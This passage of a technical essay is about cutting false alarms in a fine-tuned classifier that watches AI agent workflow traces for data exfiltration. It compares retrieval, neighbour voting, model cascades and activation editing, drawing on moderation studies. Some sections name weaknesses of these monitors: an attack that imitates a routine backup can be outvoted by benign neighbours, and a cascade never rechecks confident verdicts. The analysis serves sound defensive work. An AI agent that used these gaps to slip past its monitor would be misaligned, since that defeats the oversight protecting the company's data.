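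Easy benign traces wouldn't correct the bias. If most of them are short or come from a few standard templates, the model can keep its old shortcut or learn the templates. Similarly, if one language model writes all 160,000 traces, with one prompt for attacks and another for ordinary work, the two halves may differ in style, and the classifier could learn that difference. It would then score well on held-out traces from the same generator but fail on a company's real logs, much as the PIDS-Bench models did on outside prompts.

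A smaller dataset with matched pairs would be a better first attempt. For each malicious trace, the developer would write a harmless version with the same number of steps and similar actions, changing only what makes the original an attack. If the attack reads 2.3 MB of documents and uploads them to an unknown website, the harmless version would upload them to the company's approved archive. The other harmless traces should come from the real logs of several organisations, and the developer should reserve all the logs from at least one organisation for testing. Training a second model on the same number of unmatched traces would show whether the pairs were worth the effort.

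Training on matched pairs cannot help when the trace lacks the fact that determines the label. For example, a trace may show that an agent sent files to an outside address but not whether the company approved that address. A legitimate backup and a theft could then produce identical traces with opposite labels, and the model would need information about the company to tell them apart.

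## Retrieval and other changes that leave the weights alone

Retrieval can supply facts such as whether a company has approved an outside address. Del Rosario also proposes using it to correct the model's bias, by retrieving from a store of harmless workflows.

### The conflict with the case against prompts

Retrieved workflows reach the model as text in its input, so if no prompt can change its verdicts, they can't either.

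Del Rosario could reply that retrieved text carries information a fixed prompt can't. A fixed prompt is the same for every trace, while a search can find the past case most like the current one. It can also look up facts too numerous to list in a prompt, such as which of 5,000 outside recipients the company has approved.

The reply is convincing for facts missing from the trace, but a short program could check a recipient against the approved list without a language model.

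The reply is weaker for retrieval of similar cases. Del Rosario's enhanced prompt contained a near copy of one test trace, the emailed report, and the model still didn't label that trace BENIGN. A search could hardly have found a better match. So unless the test was faulty, the null result is stronger evidence against this kind of retrieval than against general instructions.

The proposed store also contains only harmless workflows. For an attack that uploads files to an unknown site, retrieval would add the most similar legitimate backups to the prompt, all labelled benign. A model that followed these examples would raise fewer false alarms but also miss more attacks.

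Retrieved cases can be used inside or outside the prompt. With in-prompt retrieval, the model reads the retrieved cases and gives a verdict. With neighbour voting, a program outside the model combines the model's score with the labels of the most similar stored cases. The objection based on the failed prompt applies only to in-prompt retrieval.

### Retrieved cases in the prompt

A fine-tuned classifier can learn to use retrieved cases. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights to judge requests for images. Each training prompt included the two most similar safe requests and the two most similar unsafe ones from a store. On an unfamiliar dataset, the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.229. This rose to 0.791 without retraining when the team expanded the store with 1,691 cases from that dataset and one other. Part of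 the gain may come from recognising where texts came from, since all the harmless texts in the unfamiliar dataset were photo captions from a single collection.

Another of the team's tests is less encouraging for developers who want fewer false alarms, because they need to change verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe". Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the store and removed the written explanations. The classifier then changed its verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" on 99.5% of the harmless texts, but from "unsafe" to "safe" on only 12.3% of the harmful ones. Wrongly flagged texts might be easier to clear, since the harmful texts really were harmful. With the normal store, though, the classifier had wrongly flagged only three of 8,184 harmless texts, which is too few to tell.

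Del Rosario's model was not trained with retrieved cases, and adding unfamiliar material to a fine-tuned model's prompt can worsen its performance. Beno (2025), in *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to label reviews as negative, neutral or positive, and it reached an F1 of 86.7. When Beno added a label suggested by a smaller fine-tuned model to the prompt, the F1 fell to 81.1, close to the smaller model's own 79.1, so the added text clearly influenced the larger model. Beno also noticed that performance suffered when the prompt differed even slightly from the one used in training.

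Most other studies of in-prompt retrieval use models without task-specific fine-tuning. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 934 harmful and 566 harmless texts from a working moderation system. The store held more than 105,000 short lessons drawn from past cases, each describing a common mistake and how to avoid it. The last column of the table is calculated from the two rates before it.

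| Added to the prompt | Exact category correct | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% | 95.7% | 6.4% | 3.2 |
| Random lessons | 57.0% | 90.9% | 4.4% | 3.0 |
| A fixed summary | 69.4% | 94.7% | 5.2% | 3.2 |
| Ten retrieved lessons | 82.1% | 98.8% | 7.1% | 3.7 |

Retrieval greatly improved the system's choice among its many categories of harm. It also helped the model distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones, but the model flagged texts more readily, so false alarms rose slightly. The fixed summary did not change how well the model distinguished the two, and its effect was like that of raising the threshold slightly. The differences in false alarms are small, with about 36 texts wrongly flagged when nothing was added, 29 with the summary and 40 with retrieval. A developer with access to the model's scores could perhaps reduce false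 alarms by using retrieval and raising the threshold.

False alarms rose much more in a study of game chat. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, gave OpenAI models the five most similar labelled messages for each new one. Their precision and recall figures imply these counts for 100 messages:

| Model | Toxic messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
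|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 27 of 32 | 16 of 68 |
| GPT-3.5 with retrieval | 31 of 32 | 32 of 68 |
| GPT-4 | 29 of 32 | 6 of 68 |
| GPT-4 with retrieval | 30 of 32 | 10 of 68 |

In a larger test, DistilBERT fine-tuned on messages from the same game caught about 92% of toxic messages and flagged about 4% of harmless ones, a far lower false-alarm rate than retrieval gave. But retrieval doesn't always make models flag more. *RAG-Safe* (Salinas-Medina and Liu, 2026) found that conventional retrieval pipelines consistently missed unsafe content.

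Giving a model the facts surrounding a case may not help either. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi et al., 2026) tested seven open models on simulated bank transfers, of which 0.12% were money laundering in one dataset. The prompt described the accounts and transfers around each transaction. Precision stayed between 0.94 and 1.03 times the base rate, so the models were about as precise as flagging every transaction. Adding 12 worked examples made little difference. But the prompts didn't identify the transaction to judge, and in 324 of 3,753 cases they omitted it, so these results are weak evidence about what a model could do with a clear prompt.

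None of these studies tested a fine-tuned classifier that had not responded to a better prompt. Chen's classifier had learned to read retrieved cases, and Beno's responded to added text. In-prompt retrieval remains untested on a model like Del Rosario's.

### Votes from the nearest cases

Neighbour voting avoids the problem of an unresponsive model. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced this approach for predicting text. They stored passages along with the word that followed each one. To predict a new word, they found the stored passages whose internal representations were closest to that of the current text, and averaged the neighbours' predictions with the model's own. This improved a strong language model without further training, and replacing the store adapted the model to a new subject.

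The same method works for labels. *Retrieval-Augmented Classification with Decoupled Representation* (2023) describes a version in which the developer fine-tunes a classifier, stores its training cases, and lets the nearest ones adjust each prediction. With two labels and equal votes, the formula is:

combined score = (1 − λ) × model's score + λ × share of neighbours that are harmful

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the neighbours count. *kNN-Prompt* (2022) gives a version in which closer neighbours count for more.

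Suppose the model gives a routine backup a score of 0.9, and eight of its ten nearest stored cases are benign. The share of harmful neighbours is 0.2. With λ at 0.65:

combined score = 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.445

This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the false alarm disappears. Even if the model's score were 0.9999, the combined score would be 0.48. A prompt has to overcome the model's whole margin, but averaging limits how much the model's confidence can affect the result. With λ above 0.625, eight benign neighbours out of ten keep the combined score below 0.5 even when the model's score is 1.

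The same limit applies when the model correctly flags an attack. If the attack closely imitates a routine backup and its eight neighbours are all benign, the system will label it benign, however certain the model is. An attacker who knows a company's normal workflows could exploit this. The developer therefore has to choose λ by measuring both error rates on labelled cases that aren't in the store.

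Retrieving similar examples can correct some shortcuts that a classifier learned in training. *k-Nearest Neighbor Augmented Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2017) gives the example of a news item about President George W. Bush's campaign website being inaccessible from abroad. In the training data, his name appeared 1,659 times in world news and 299 times in science and technology, and the original network classified the item as world news. After the researchers added a memory of nearest neighbours, the network retrieved a very similar story about the website and correctly classified the item as science and technology.

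Retrieval works only if the measure of similarity doesn't share the classifier's shortcut. If Del Rosario's model represents traces mainly by their number of steps, a search using its activations will find other traces of the same length. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) reports that the nearest neighbours in a model's representations can reveal such misleading patterns. The neighbours are therefore useful for diagnosis, but this is also a reason to measure similarity with a separate model.

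### A moderation system that relies on votes alone

In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the classifier's verdict with a vote among similar labelled posts. Their system moderates posts on RedNote, a Chinese social network, for hostility between men and women. One model summarises each post in fixed fields, such as its topic, main claim and most telling phrases. Another model turns the summary into a list of numbers, which a search uses to find the 16 closest of 40,000 labelled posts. Each of the 16 that is similar enough to the new post counts as a vote for its own label. If none is similar enough, a person reviews the new post.

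The team then added exemptions to the policy, for example for factual discussion of one individual. This changed the correct labels of 20% of the posts. The table shows the share of safe posts that each system failed to label safe. For CaseLaw, this includes any safe posts it sent to a person.

| System | Original policy | After the policy change |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with the policy in its prompt | 45.5% | 44.7% |
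| Fine-tuned model | 15.0% | 32.5% |
| Class-RAG | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| CaseLaw | 11.7% | 12.0% |

CaseLaw also identified 90.1% of high-risk posts under the original policy, compared with 76.2% for the fine-tuned model, so it didn't reduce false alarms by missing more high-risk posts. The results under the original policy are the fairer comparison because Lu and colleagues updated the labels in CaseLaw's store after the policy change, and a fine-tuned model that keeps its old weights would naturally lag behind a store with new labels. It's unclear whether they also updated the labels for Class-RAG.

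In their other experiments, results were better when the store was larger, its labels were more balanced, and fewer of its cases had near duplicates. The average F1 across the four risk levels rose from 64.0 with 1,000 cases to 83.8 with 40,000. With 40,000 cases, it fell to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5 when three quarters of the cases had near duplicates.

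Del Rosario's store of 10,000 harmless workflows would be too unbalanced for voting, because every neighbour would be labelled "benign". It would also need attacks, preferably ones that resemble the harmless cases. Thousands of copies of the same nightly backup would add little.

Comparing summaries instead of the original text also helped. On a balanced set of 2,000 posts, the system failed to label 12.0% of safe posts correctly with summaries and 31.2% with the original text. Useful fields in a summary of a workflow trace might include the type of data, the recipient, and whether the company has approved that recipient.

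### A second model for uncertain cases

Another option is a cascade, which passes difficult cases from the classifier to a more capable model. Huang and colleagues built one from the fine-tuned judges that had gained little from better prompts. They measured a judge's confidence by how concentrated its probabilities were on a few tokens, compared with those of the model it was trained from. They then used GPT-4 to judge the 50% of cases with the lowest confidence.

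| System | SALAD-Bench | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM alone | 82.8% | 82.4% | 68.2% |
| JudgeLM with GPT-4 for half the cases | 96.4% | 84.5% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4 alone | 98.8% | 84.2% | 75.8% |

The cascade came close to GPT-4's accuracy, and slightly exceeded it on one test, with half as many GPT-4 calls. It worked because the judges made more of their mistakes when their confidence was lower.

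A cascade of this kind can't correct a classifier's confident errors, because it accepts confident verdicts without checking them. A false alarm with log-odds of 9 would never reach GPT-4. The tiers that Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen propose for game chat have the same weakness, since they automatically remove any message that an early tier scores above 95%. DeBERTa's high scores for harmless prompts in PIDS-Bench show that such errors can be common.

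A developer who mainly wants fewer false alarms could instead send every flagged case to the second model, regardless of confidence. Suppose the second model catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless workflows, and its errors are independent of the first model's. For the company with 10,000 workflows a day, 1% of them malicious, the results would be:

| Set-up | Calls to the second model | Attacks caught | False alarms |
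|---|---|---|---|
| Del Rosario's model alone | 0 | 60 | about 6,600 |
| Second model checks everything labelled MALICIOUS | about 6,660 | 54 | 330 |
| Second model checks every workflow | 10,000 | 90 | 495 |

The second model removes 95% of the false alarms, but Del Rosario's model contributes little. Using Del Rosario's model as a filter saves a third of the calls to the second model, but it loses 36 attacks and gives slightly lower precision than the second model alone (14% against 15%). A first stage is worthwhile only if it clears mostly harmless cases, and nothing in Del Rosario's labels suggests that the model can do this.

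### Editing the model's activations

A developer who has the weights can also alter the model's activations as it runs. One way is to collect harmless cases that the model passes and similar ones that it wrongly flags, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. The resulting direction may represent the model's tendency to flag. Collecting cases that the model passes is difficult with Del Rosario's model, because it labeled none of the harmless test traces BENIGN. A developer would have to find other traces that it passes, or compare traces it labels MALICIOUS with those it labels SUSPICIOUS.

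The effect of an edit depends on how the developer uses this direction. Let *r* be the direction, scaled to length 1. If the edit is made to the final vector *h*, the formula given earlier for the log-odds leads to two results:

subtracting a fixed amount *a*: change in log-odds = −*a* × *r* · (*w*₁ − *w*₂)

removing the direction entirely: change in log-odds = −(*h* · *r*) × *r* · (*w*₁ − *w*₂)

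Subtracting a fixed amount from the log-odds changes every case equally, so it has the same effect as raising the threshold. Removing the direction changes each case in proportion to *h* · *r*, its component along that direction. Suppose a false alarm and a real attack both have log-odds of 4, and *r* · (*w*₁ − *w*₂) is 1. If *h* · *r* is 5 for the false alarm and 2 for the attack, their log-odds become −1 and 2, so the false alarm disappears and the model still detects the attack. If *h* · *r* is 5 for both, the model misses the attack as well.

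Edits to earlier layers have less predictable effects because later layers process the result. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* provides the closest evidence, finding that steering changes how many examples a model needs in its prompt. An edit might therefore make a classifier respond to a prompt that had failed before. But those experiments didn't measure false alarms in a fine-tuned detector, so the finding is only a reason to try such an edit.

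### What each option needs

The table compares these options with adjusting the threshold and retraining. The amounts of labelled data are rough estimates.

| Option | Labelled cases | Access | Extra time per case | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold or prior correction | Hundreds, to choose and test the setting | Scores | None | Recheck when the mix of cases changes |
| In-prompt retrieval | Hundreds to many thousands | Prompt | A search and a longer prompt | Correct and replace stored cases |
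| Neighbour voting | Thousands, both harmful and harmless | Scores, or none if neighbours decide alone | A search, and perhaps a summary | As above, and keep the labels balanced |
| Second model for uncertain cases | Hundreds, to set the cut-off | Scores | A second call for some cases | Retest when either model changes |
| Second model for all flagged cases | Hundreds, for testing | Labels | A second call for each flag | Retest when either model changes |
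| Activation editing | Dozens to hundreds for each verdict | Weights | Almost none | Repeat after retraining |
| Retraining | Hundreds to many thousands | Weights | None | Repeat when the policy changes |

In Sun and Zhang's tests, a request took 0.30 seconds with the fixed summary and 0.58 with retrieval when the server reused its work on the unchanging part of the prompt. Without that reuse, the summary took 4.90 seconds and retrieval took 1.49, because the summary was much longer than the retrieved lessons. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen estimated that a million messages would cost about $5 with DistilBERT and $1,400 with GPT-4, at 2025 prices.

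A retrieval store is quicker to update than a model's weights. Chen and colleagues estimate that changing the store takes minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, report using retrieval to enforce rules against new kinds of violation within days. But someone still has to check the labels. Lu and colleagues add a batch of new cases only if human reviewers agree with at least 95% of the labels in a sample.

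Neighbour voting suits Del Rosario's model better than in-prompt retrieval because it doesn't require the model to respond to its prompt. A developer could build one store of harmful and harmless traces and use it to test both methods. The test should also include the neighbours' votes without the model's score. If the votes alone do just as well, the company can stop running the fine-tuned model.
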